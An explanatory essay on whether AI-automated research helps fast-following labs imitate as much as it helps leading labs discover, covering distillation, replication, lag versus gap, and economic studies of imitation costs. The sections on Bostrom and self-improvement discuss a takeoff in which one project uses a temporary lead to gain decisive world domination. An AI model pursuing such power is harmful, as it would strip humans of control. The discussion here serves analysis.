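# Does AI speed up fast followers' imitation as much as leading labs' research?

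## Leading labs, followers and what it means to catch up

A fast follower is an AI lab that reaches a capability soon after the leading lab does, partly by learning from what the leader did. When OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, in 2024, several other labs had their own within months. Since then the leading labs have handed a growing part of their research to AI systems, and people who study the industry disagree about how this will affect leads. Some expect a lab with slightly better AI to do research slightly faster, build a better model still, and widen its lead permanently. Others answer that followers have AI too, and that AI makes both copying and inventing easier, so followers will catch up faster as the frontier moves faster.

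The leader at any given time is the lab with the most capable model, released or not. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, reports that labs often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. Anyone who compares only released models may therefore misjudge the lead. Followers also sometimes develop new methods themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that followed OpenAI in building reasoning models, has devised training and design methods that larger labs are free to copy.

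### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The lab sets these numbers by training the model. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make later predictions more accurate. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so the lab uses post-training to make it a useful one. The lab first trains it on examples of good answers and then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reasoning models, which work through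 a problem at length before answering, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning.

Real training doesn't divide neatly into two stages. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) catalogues over sixty tasks that make up the work of a frontier lab. Epoch considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because tasks like writing experiment code occur at every stage.

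Many smaller training runs also precede the one that produces a finished model. A researcher proposes a change, such as a different mixture of data, trains small models with and without it, and checks whether the benefit persists in larger models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers at the company design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

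According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the computing power that AI labs pay for goes to experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs with far less computing power than the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A lab that copies a method can hope to skip many of the failed experiments that its inventor had to pay for. If the method has to go into a new model, though, both labs must wait for the training run, which might take three months, to use Epoch AI's illustrative figure.

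### The part that AI systems do now

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineering tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or finding out why it crashed, and scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas should get computing power. Automation has gone furthest in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

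OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer, into the six phases of Epoch AI's catalogue: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with large increases in technical help and in the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. By then there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still involved at least one human intervention.

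Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic reports that Claude's judgement about goals has large gaps but is improving. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Epoch AI uses the same word in its catalogue for work in which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves.

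Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The outside evaluator METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data, has estimated the speed-up there. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

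Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but the gap between eight and the earlier figure of two also reflects the fact that code is only one input to research. A lab that writes code faster still has to wait for experiments and training runs to finish and for people to make decisions. The relevant measure for a race is therefore the overall speed-up, which is how many times faster the whole process runs, including the parts that automation does not shorten.

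### Discovery and four kinds of imitation

Discovery means finding a method or capability that nobody has yet shown to work. Imitation means reaching a capability that another lab has already shown, by any route, lawful or unlawful, except taking the model file. The two can involve much the same daily work, but they differ in how much the lab knows at the outset. An imitator may have a full description of the method or almost nothing, but it always knows that the capability is achievable. Epoch AI suggests that this knowledge alone can have a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces the others that the effort is worthwhile and they commit substantial resources to it.

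In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used this dependence on prior knowledge to build a test. They picked a training technique that human researchers had recently published and that the AI models had never seen, and asked the models to come up with something as good. For the models, the task was a proxy for discovery, although it would have been imitation for anyone who had read about the technique. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gain.

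Rivals can start imitating a leading lab's advance only once they can see at least part of it, whether through a release, a publication, a departing employee or a leak. Exposure refers to both when an advance becomes visible and how much of it does. Labs try to limit exposure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

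Followers imitate in four main ways, and each depends on a different sort of exposure.

*Replication* means rebuilding the same method and getting the same result, so replicators need to know, or work out, how the original was made. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although public information was limited.

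*Performance matching* means reaching the same score or behaviour as a leading lab's model by any method, so it strictly requires only a target. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but other labs didn't need to find the same method as long as their own models could reason about as well. Some managed this with several times less training computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth as much as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

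*Reverse engineering* means working out how a product functions by examining and testing it from outside. For example, a company could subscribe to a rival's coding assistant, give it hundreds of varied jobs, and infer from the results how the assistant splits up a task and when it checks its own work. The company could then write software that does the same. It needs access to the product, but it doesn't need anyone to tell it how the product works internally.

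*Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from the Qwen family on outputs from its R1 model, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark where R1 scored 97.3%. A follower using this method needs a large number of answers from the leader's model but doesn't need to know how that model learned to produce them.

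In practice, followers combine these routes. A follower might replicate a published training method, distil a rival's answers to get started, and then close the remaining gap with its own reinforcement learning. The routes are still worth separating because AI may speed them up by very different amounts. An agent that writes good code is a great help in rebuilding a method from a description, but much less help when the obstacle is that the leader has not released the model. Theft of a model's weights would end a lead without any imitation, but it falls outside the question because its speed depends on computer security rather than on how fast anyone does research.

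### Calendar lag and capability gap

There are two ways to measure how far behind a follower is. The calendar lag is the time between the leader reaching a given level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities on the same day. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes little error while the frontier advances at a steady pace but much more once it speeds up.

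Suppose capability is measured in points and the leader gains one point a month. A follower six months behind is then six points lower. If the leader speeds up to two points a month and the follower stays six months behind, the gap grows to twelve points. To keep the gap at six points, the follower would have to cut its lag to three months.

| Leader's pace | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
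| 1 point a month | 6 months | 6 points |
| 2 points a month | 6 months | 12 points |
| 2 points a month | 3 months | 6 points |

At a steady pace, the gap equals the pace multiplied by the lag. When the leader accelerates, the gap widens gradually. In the example, it takes six months to grow from six points to twelve, because the follower is still repeating progress from the leader's earlier, slower months. A doubling of the leader's pace is plausible. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as a sign that the company has already crossed it.

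Whether to measure the gap or the lag depends on the question. A government comparing its cyber defences with a rival's attack tools needs to know the gap, because its defences will face the tools the rival has at the time. To estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads from one lab to several, it needs to know the lag.

This is why the question of whether AI speeds up followers "as much as" leaders has no answer as it stands. Suppose AI makes everybody twice as fast at everything, so that the industry moves from the first row of the table to the third. Followers now arrive in half the time, but they are exactly as far below the leader as before. Two observers could agree on these facts, yet one could conclude that AI has helped followers greatly and the other that it has made no difference. In the second row, a constant lag can be mistaken for keeping up even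 though the follower is falling further below the leader.

One solution is to compare the two processes before comparing the two labs. Discovery runs from the day a lab takes up a problem to the day it has a model that solves it. Imitation runs from exposure to the day the follower has a model that does the same. The overall speed-up of each process is the time it takes without automated research divided by the shorter time it takes with it. The question is then whether automation speeds up the whole process of imitation by the same factor as the whole process of discovery.

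A speed-up here means the factor by which AI shortens the whole process of discovery or imitation. If discovery falls from 24 months to 12 and imitation from six to three, both speed up by a factor of two, even though discovery saves four times as many months. If imitation consists of one month of coding and three months of training, agents that code ten times faster shorten it from 4 months to 3.1, an overall speed-up of about 1.3. Imitation time is counted only from exposure, when rivals first see what there is to copy. A leader that keeps a model in-house for four months therefore adds four months to the calendar lag, however quickly its rivals can copy what they eventually see.

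## The argument that automation helps followers as much as leaders

If automated research makes the leader faster at inventing and the follower faster at copying, the leader gains nothing on the follower unless AI is better at the first job than at the second, or unless the leader can keep its tools or its results to itself. The full argument has five premises:

1. Followers can use automated researchers too, either by renting them or by building their own.
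2. The work of imitation is work that AI can do.
3. Imitation is at least as easy to automate as discovery.
4. Rivals can see enough of the leader's advances to copy them.
5. The things that automation can't supply, such as chips and training time, don't favour the leader enough to cancel the effect.

Each premise is a matter of degree, so followers may get part of the benefit even where one of them is shaky.

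Followers already use AI for some of their research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this is starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, says that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their own AI research. Premise 1 would fail if the best automated researchers stayed inside the leading labs and followers could get only much worse ones. If a study like METR's of Anthropic found hardly any acceleration at a follower, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

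The second premise is that AI can automate much of the work of copying a method. A follower has to read whatever the inventor has published, write the code, run experiments and compare the results with the original. Most of this is engineering, where automation has gone furthest. But some of the necessary knowledge may exist only in people's heads. An experienced researcher might recognize in the first hours of a training run that it will fail, but be unable to explain how they know. A direct test is to give AI agents a published method and a fixed budget and see whether they can reproduce the result without help. Repeated failure, even with a complete description, would count against the premise.

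Premise 3 is a comparison, so evidence that AI is good at imitation isn't enough to establish it. The main reason to believe it is that an agent trying to reproduce a known result can check each attempt against that result, and AI is very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Discovery also requires deciding which goals are worth pursuing, and people still make most of those decisions. The premise would be false if AI sped up discovery by a larger factor than imitation, which could happen even if imitation still took less work. Suppose AI cut the work needed for a discovery from 1,000 days to 100, and for an imitation from 100 days to 50. Imitation would still take half as long, but AI would have made discovery ten times faster and imitation only twice as fast.

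Premise 4 can hold even when the leader hides part of an advance. Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that OpenAI's o1 showed users its final answers but not its reasoning. DeepSeek still produced a model with similar results about four months after the first version of o1 came out. Evidence against the premise would be a case where rivals knew a capability existed, had enough computing power to build it, and still failed for years because they couldn't tell how it worked. A leader that kept a much stronger model secret for a year would be a simpler counterexample.

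The last premise covers whatever AI researchers can't produce by working harder, including chips, electricity, money and the months that a training run takes. These constraints can make automation speed up the leader more than the follower, even when both labs face the same ones. Suppose a discovery takes 21 months of research and three months of training, and copying it takes three months of research and the same three months of training. Agents that do research ten times faster would cut the discovery from 24 months to 5.1, a 4.7-fold speed-up, and the copy from six months to 3.3, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

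Training time may also shrink, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Premise 5 would be wrong if followers with equally good agents and full knowledge of the leader's methods still fell steadily further behind.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

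The economist Parker Whitfill gave a simple version of the argument in response to the idea that self-improving AI will make America's lead over China permanent. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would then be ahead, and would have spent far less on research because OpenAI had paid to develop the earlier models.

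The example is persuasive about cost but less so about who ends up ahead. OpenAI would have GPT-8 first, so the follower would need some other advantage to reach GPT-9 sooner. Renting GPT-8 gives the follower a researcher but not a model to build on. If the follower's own best model is at the level of GPT-6, the rented researcher must first bring it up to the level of GPT-8 without knowing exactly how OpenAI did it. Still, if anyone can rent GPT-8, owning it is not much of an advantage in the next round, and OpenAI's spending on GPT-7 has partly benefited its competitors.

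Whitfill asked whether OpenAI could legally or technically stop GPT-8 from helping competitors. Most replies proposed ways to avoid the problem by not selling GPT-8 freely.

OpenAI could keep the model for its own researchers and sell a much weaker one. Followers could then no longer rent the best automated researcher (premise 1), and they would learn less about what the best model can do (premise 4). But OpenAI would lose the income from its best product, and the policy would fail if another leading lab sold a model nearly as good, because followers would rent that one.

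Alternatively, OpenAI could sell GPT-8 but limit how much each customer can use it. If automated research takes a lot of computing power, a limit that ordinary customers never notice might still prevent large-scale research. This too is an objection to premise 1, but it works only if the lab can tell who its customers are. Anthropic says Chinese labs already create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its controls and those of other American companies.

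A leader could also release only narrow models, or products that its AI has made. A model that designs proteins would not help train GPT-9, so followers would again be unable to rent an AI researcher. They could still see what the products do and try to match them, so this reply leaves much of premise 4 unrefuted.

Labs already take some milder precautions. OpenAI, which says that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors can't train on it. This bears on premise 4 because it is meant to limit what followers can learn from a model they have access to.

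All these replies are about access. Nobody who made them denied that AI can do the work of copying, or argued that AI is better at discovery than at imitation. If the replies are right, a leader keeps its lead by withholding things from followers, and the lead lasts as long as it can keep withholding them.

### When machines do the copying

By 2019, well before AI agents could do much research, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones had considered automated imitation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They imagine machines that work out "in no time" how to imitate the most advanced technologies, which is a stronger assumption than premises 2 and 3 require. Even with such machines, they expect poor countries to fall further behind rather than catch up quickly.

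Their reason is that poor countries may be unable to borrow enough to buy the machines, while rich countries can afford them. In rich countries, machines take over learning existing technologies, and researchers devote all their effort to inventing new ones. Researchers in poor countries still have to learn about new technologies themselves, which takes up a growing share of their time. Rich countries invent faster while poor ones copy at much the same speed as before, so the gap between them widens.

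The conclusion holds only if premise 1 fails. If poor countries could rent the machines cheaply, they could copy each new technology almost as soon as it appeared, and the same assumptions about AI would lead to convergence. Aghion and colleagues offer the idea as a conjecture, without a formal model or data. Their assumption about credit also fits AI labs poorly, since a follower can pay to use a rival's model instead of buying a superintelligent machine outright. But a shortage of chips, or a leader's refusal to sell, could put even a well-funded follower in the poor countries' position by preventing it from running enough automated researchers.

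Aghion and colleagues also think easy copying would make inventors more secretive. To get a patent, an inventor has to publish a description of the invention. If a machine can turn that description into a copy at once, a trade secret may offer better protection. As AI gets better at copying, leaders have more reason to hide their methods, so the same progress that supports premises 2 and 3 may weaken premise 4. Fast copying might also reduce the incentive to invent.

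### The older dispute about self-improving AI

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether self-improvement would entrench an AI project's lead. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, possibly so fast that a project with a small lead would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson replied that growth usually comes from many innovations in many organisations, which trade with one another and copy one another's ideas. The gains from farming and industry had spread well beyond the places where they began, and he expected AI projects that shared and traded their work to beat any project that worked alone.

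Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about premise 4. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned, so one project's progress would help another little. Later evidence favours Hanson on this point, because DeepSeek's distillation of R1 worked on Qwen models, which a different company had designed. That evidence doesn't address Yudkowsky's separate claim about speed. If one project could go from ordinary to overwhelming ability within weeks, its rivals would have no time to copy anything.

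In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world completely. He argues that whether the first project to build superintelligent AI would gain such an advantage depends on how long the "takeoff" from human-level to far superhuman ability lasts, compared with how far behind the next project is. In earlier technological races, including those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the second country typically arrived a few months to a few years after the first. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would therefore probably end before the second project began its own. If it lasted for decades, ideas would have time to spread and several projects would probably advance together.

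An equation that Aghion and colleagues use for self-improving AI helps to show what happens in between. If A is the ability of an AI system that works on improving itself, then

dA/dt = A^(1 + φ)

The left-hand side is the speed at which ability grows, and φ (phi) determines whether progress gets easier or harder as the system improves. If φ is above zero, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If φ is zero, ability grows by a steady percentage. If φ is below zero, percentage growth slows down. Aghion and colleagues point out that innovation in general seems to be getting harder, which suggests a low φ. One explanation is that inventors find the easiest ideas first, and greater ability doesn't add to the supply of ideas. That would slow a leader more than a follower, who copies ideas that others have already found.

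Now take the case most favourable to the leader. Two labs have equal resources, φ is 1, and neither learns anything from the other, but one starts six months before the other. Each doubling of ability then takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the two labs progress as follows:

| Months since the leader started | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's ability relative to follower's | Calendar lag |
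|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times | 6 months |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 times | 6 months |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times | 6 months |

The follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader because both labs follow the same curve. Self-improvement alone doesn't lengthen this lag, but it makes being six months behind much more serious. The lag grows only if the leader has something else that the follower lacks, such as more chips, and shrinks only if the follower copies. If progress eventually reaches a limit, the follower gets there six months after the leader, unless the leader has used its temporary superiority to prevent it. Bostrom's worry about domination concerns this six-month period.

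### What the leading labs expect

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that America's lead could last if China couldn't get enough chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Both countries would have such AI if China could get the chips; otherwise, only the US and its allies would have it, at least for a while. He said it was unclear whether that situation would last, but he saw a possibility that, because AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

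Amodei was writing about countries, and he expected several American companies to have enough chips, so his argument gives no reason to think that one American lab will leave the others behind. It is mainly an objection to premise 5, since the follower's problem is a shortage of hardware. He also thought R1 had appeared when imitation was unusually easy. Labs were still spending little on reinforcement learning, and spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies with a strong pre-trained model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

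In its paper on 2028, Anthropic explains that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more improvements to its algorithms. This advantage compounds as AI models do more of the research and help build their successors. The company estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026, and thinks that the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

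That forecast assumes new policies. Anthropic wants governments to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese labs' use of foreign data centres and prevent them from distilling American models. In its scenario without these measures, Chinese labs remain only a few months behind, partly because they keep using American AI for their research. Anthropic thus accepts that premises 1 and 4 largely hold today and is asking governments to make them false. The measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially by weakening its competitors. However, Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company at the front also accelerates the rest of the field.

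Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks the leading labs have begun to pull away. In an April 2026 podcast interview, 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), the host asked him whether AI models would become interchangeable or one or two would pull ahead. Hassabis replied that the "three or four leading labs", as the transcript in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis* puts it, have coding and mathematics tools that help them build the next generation of models. He added that existing ideas are becoming harder to improve on, so labs that can invent new ones will have a bigger advantage over the next few years.

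Followers can use coding assistants too, so the point about tools conflicts with premise 1 only if the leading labs have much better tools than the ones they sell. The point about ideas is harder to answer. A lab that can only copy can never take the lead, and it has to stop when it runs out of things to copy. But its lag in months needn't grow as long as it can copy each new idea. Later in the interview Hassabis says that the open-source community usually takes about six months to work out the leading labs' ideas and reimplement them, and he expects that to stay much the same. If progress is speeding up, this is consistent with his remark about pulling away, because a constant six-month lag then means a growing capability gap.

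Hassabis has also said that inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it, as Dataconomy reported. He was explaining why Chinese labs, whose engineering he considers world-class, had in his view not yet produced breakthroughs of their own. If the ratio is even roughly right, followers already needed far less effort than leaders before AI did any of the work. But the ratio doesn't settle premise 3, because AI could reduce the effort of inventing by a larger factor than the effort of copying and still leave copying much easier.

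## Why copying usually costs less than inventing

Hassabis's factor of 100 is far above anything economists have measured in other industries. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms (Mansfield 1984, *R&D and Innovation*). On average, legally copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long.

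Part of the difference arises because Mansfield's cost of copying covers everything up to the product's launch: applied research, specifying the product, building a prototype or pilot plant, buying plant and equipment, and starting up manufacturing and marketing. A copier needs a factory as much as the inventor did. Research's share of the original cost explained much of the variation between products, which makes sense if research is the part a copier can largely avoid. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalents to the factory are the final training run and the chips that serve customers.

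Mansfield also timed each copy from the start of the copier's own research, which leaves out the months before a rival noticed the product or decided to copy it. Copying would have taken longer if he had measured from exposure to the product.

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports that the cost of copying relative to inventing varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as inventing. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the inventing firm estimated the cost of copying, though it may not be the best judge of that.

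Two surveys of managers found similar results. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 American research managers in 130 lines of business what it would cost to duplicate a rival's innovation well enough to affect the market, as a share of the inventor's research and development spending. Harabi, in *Innovation versus Imitation*, surveyed 358 Swiss firms on the same subject in 1988. The American figures below are for products and give the range that the median industry fell into. The Swiss figures are medians for products and manufacturing processes together.

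| Innovation | Cost of copying, US | Cost of copying, Switzerland | Time to copy, US | Time to copy, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 80% | 1–3 years | 2 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 50% | 1–3 years | 16 months |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 70% | 1–3 years | 18 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 40% | 6–12 months | 10 months |

These are informed opinions, and American managers in the same industry often disagreed about the cost. But the American survey compared the cost of copying with the inventor's research and development alone, excluding factories and marketing, and copying still looked expensive. That suggests copiers repeat much of the development work and save mainly on research. Development is largely engineering, which is also the part of AI research that agents now do best.

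### Why copiers need researchers of their own

Levin and colleagues also asked how well different ways of learning about a rival's new product worked, on a scale from one to seven. Independent research scored highest, at 5.00, followed by reverse engineering at 4.83 and licensing at 4.62. Hiring the rival's researchers scored 4.08, publications and technical meetings 4.07, patents 4.01 and talking to the rival's employees 3.64.

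Reverse engineering scored only 4.07 for manufacturing processes, because a finished product reveals less about how its maker produced it. Similarly, customers can learn a good deal about what a language model does, but they can learn much less from its answers about how the lab trained it.

The best way to learn about someone else's invention is to do your own research. One manager explained that working out what a competitor had done often helped his firm's research in other areas too. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, offer a more general explanation. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and much of that knowledge comes from its own research.

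Cohen and Levinthal cite a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they already understood many of the concepts. Firms also build on what they already know, so one that stays out of a field early on may later be unable to make sense of what its rivals publish.

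The cost of a single copy understates what a copier has spent, because the copier has usually been paying for a research department for years. That expense may be why so few firms can copy a major innovation. In the American survey, the median industry had only three to five firms that could.

AI agents could widen that circle. An agent that has learned from most of the published literature has extensive prior knowledge that a follower can rent by the hour, though familiarity with the follower's own systems is harder to rent. Cohen and Levinthal stress that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on whether information reaches the people who can use it, as well as on what its employees know.

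They also argue that learning what others know and solving new problems are such similar abilities that people develop them in much the same way. If that holds for AI systems, an agent that improves at copying will improve at inventing too. Any large difference in how much AI speeds up each would then have to come from the circumstances of the work, such as how clear the goal is and how long each test takes.

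### What an imitator knows at the start

An imitator knows that the capability is achievable, whereas an inventor has to decide how long to persist with an idea that may never work. Even a rumour of success can prompt an attempt. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. On 1 September 2026 they set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. A week later the company announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians make it hard to tell how much of the result was due to the rumours alone.

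When attempts take little time and compute, automation reduces the advantage of knowing beforehand which problems are solvable. A lab that can try every open problem in a week has little need for that knowledge. The advantage remains when an attempt requires a large training run, because no lab can afford many runs of that size on a guess.

The imitator also has a fixed target, so it spends less time deciding what to try. This currently makes imitation easier to automate, because agents help more with engineering than with deciding what to try. Suppose that inventing a method takes 50 days of deciding and 50 days of engineering, and that copying it takes five days of deciding and the same 50 days of engineering. Agents that make engineering ten times faster cut inventing from 100 days to 55, a 1.8-fold speedup, and copying from 55 days to ten, a 5.5-fold speedup. If agents then make deciding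 ten times faster as well, inventing and copying both become ten times faster than they were originally, so copying no longer gains more.

An imitator can also test its work against a fixed target. If a rival's model solves 80% of a set of programming problems and the copy solves 60%, the copy isn't finished. Agents can work towards the rival's score for days with little supervision. An inventor often has no such target, and a method that improves a small model may turn out to be useless in a large one. Automation enlarges the imitator's advantage wherever the inventor has to rely on judgement, but much less where both have an equally good test, as when the goal is to make a program run faster or to prove a theorem that a computer can check. However, a copy can match the original's score and still be worse at everything the test leaves out.

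Finally, an imitator can skip dead ends. Suppose an inventor sees ten equally promising directions, of which one works, and tries them one after another. On average it will make 5.5 attempts before it has a working method. An imitator who knows the right direction makes one. Both then pay for a final training run. If an attempt costs c, there are N directions and the final run costs F, the expected costs are

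inventor: c × (N + 1)/2 + F

imitator: c + F

The table shows what happens to the two costs when the final run costs 20 and automation makes each attempt ten times cheaper.

| | Cost of an attempt | Directions | Inventor pays | Imitator pays | Copying as a share of inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 10 | 75 | 30 | 40% |
| Cheaper attempts | 1 | 10 | 25.5 | 21 | 82% |
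| Cheaper attempts, wider search | 1 | 100 | 70.5 | 21 | 30% |

When attempts cost almost nothing, avoiding the failed ones saves very little. In the second row, copying is still cheaper, but the inventor's cost has fallen by two thirds and the imitator's by less than a third. The advantage might return, as the third row shows, if labs respond to cheap attempts by taking on problems with a hundred possible directions, because the inventor again pays for many failures that the imitator avoids. The third row is more likely to describe AI research if good ideas become harder to find, as Hassabis expects.

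How much time an imitator saves depends on how many chips the inventor has. An inventor with enough chips could try all ten directions at once. It would still pay for every failure, but might need little more time than the imitator. An inventor short of chips would have to queue its experiments, and an imitator would save weeks by knowing which ones to leave out.

Imitators don't avoid every dead end, which helps explain why MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend so much on experiments. Labs that publish a method usually describe what worked, so a follower who changes the method may repeat failures the inventor never reported.

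### What a description leaves out

Missing details can cancel all these savings. Mansfield found that when a product cost at least as much to copy as to invent, the inventor often had superior know-how from long experience with related products. Patents didn't disclose it, and rivals couldn't easily get it elsewhere, at least for a time. The American survey found that duplication was also very expensive in guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, despite weak patent protection. Levin and colleagues attribute this to the products' complexity.

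Secrecy could protect an inventor better than a patent. A patent typically raised the cost of copying by only 11%. For two of the unpatented products in Mansfield's sample, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker because of the information it would have disclosed.

Agents can replace some missing information with trial and error. Suppose a paper omits five settings, each with four plausible values. There are 1,024 combinations, but if the settings don't affect one another, they can be tested separately in 20 tests. A team of agents could run 20 small tests in an afternoon. But if some settings matter only in a very large model, each test of them is a major training run, and the inventor's experience still gives it an advantage.

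Cheap experiments thus let followers find more results themselves, so the inventor's publications help them less and its secrets hinder them less. Automation may also put more know-how in writing, because people have to write instructions for agents, and the agents leave records of what they tried. A lab could then pass its experience on to new staff more easily, but a leak would reveal more.

### AlphaFold 2

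The academics who came close to matching AlphaFold 2 worked from a partial description, before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI explains that they knew its broad design. A single network predicted a protein's shape from a set of related protein sequences. It used attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input against one another, and a final module designed to handle shapes consistently however they are rotated. The academics didn't know the exact architecture, the formulas used to score errors during training or the other training innovations. Google DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold.

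The academics therefore had most of an imitator's advantages. They knew accurate prediction was achievable, knowing the broad design helped them avoid many dead ends, and a public competition gave them a precise test. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on that test and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. A higher score means the predicted shapes are closer to the real ones. The ten-point difference may partly reflect the details they lacked, but the academics also used only about half as much computing power for training.

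RoseTTAFold's training run took four weeks of the roughly seven months. If agents had done everything else ten times faster, the copy would have taken about a month and a half. That estimate is optimistic, since many of the earlier experiments were probably training runs too.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI revealed less of its method when it announced o1. Rivals could see how well the model did on difficult problems but not its full reasoning or its training procedure, and several still followed within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of the announcement, and finds this believable. Even if this is true, Anthropic was more than two weeks behind, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

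These labs learned less about their target than the academics had learned about AlphaFold 2, yet some matched their target more fully. One reason is that their strong pre-trained models and experienced researchers already gave them much of the absorptive capacity they needed. Reasoning was also unusually rewarding to copy because it improved efficiency far more than most innovations do. And a lab could mark its model's answers to mathematics problems automatically, which gave it a good test at every step.

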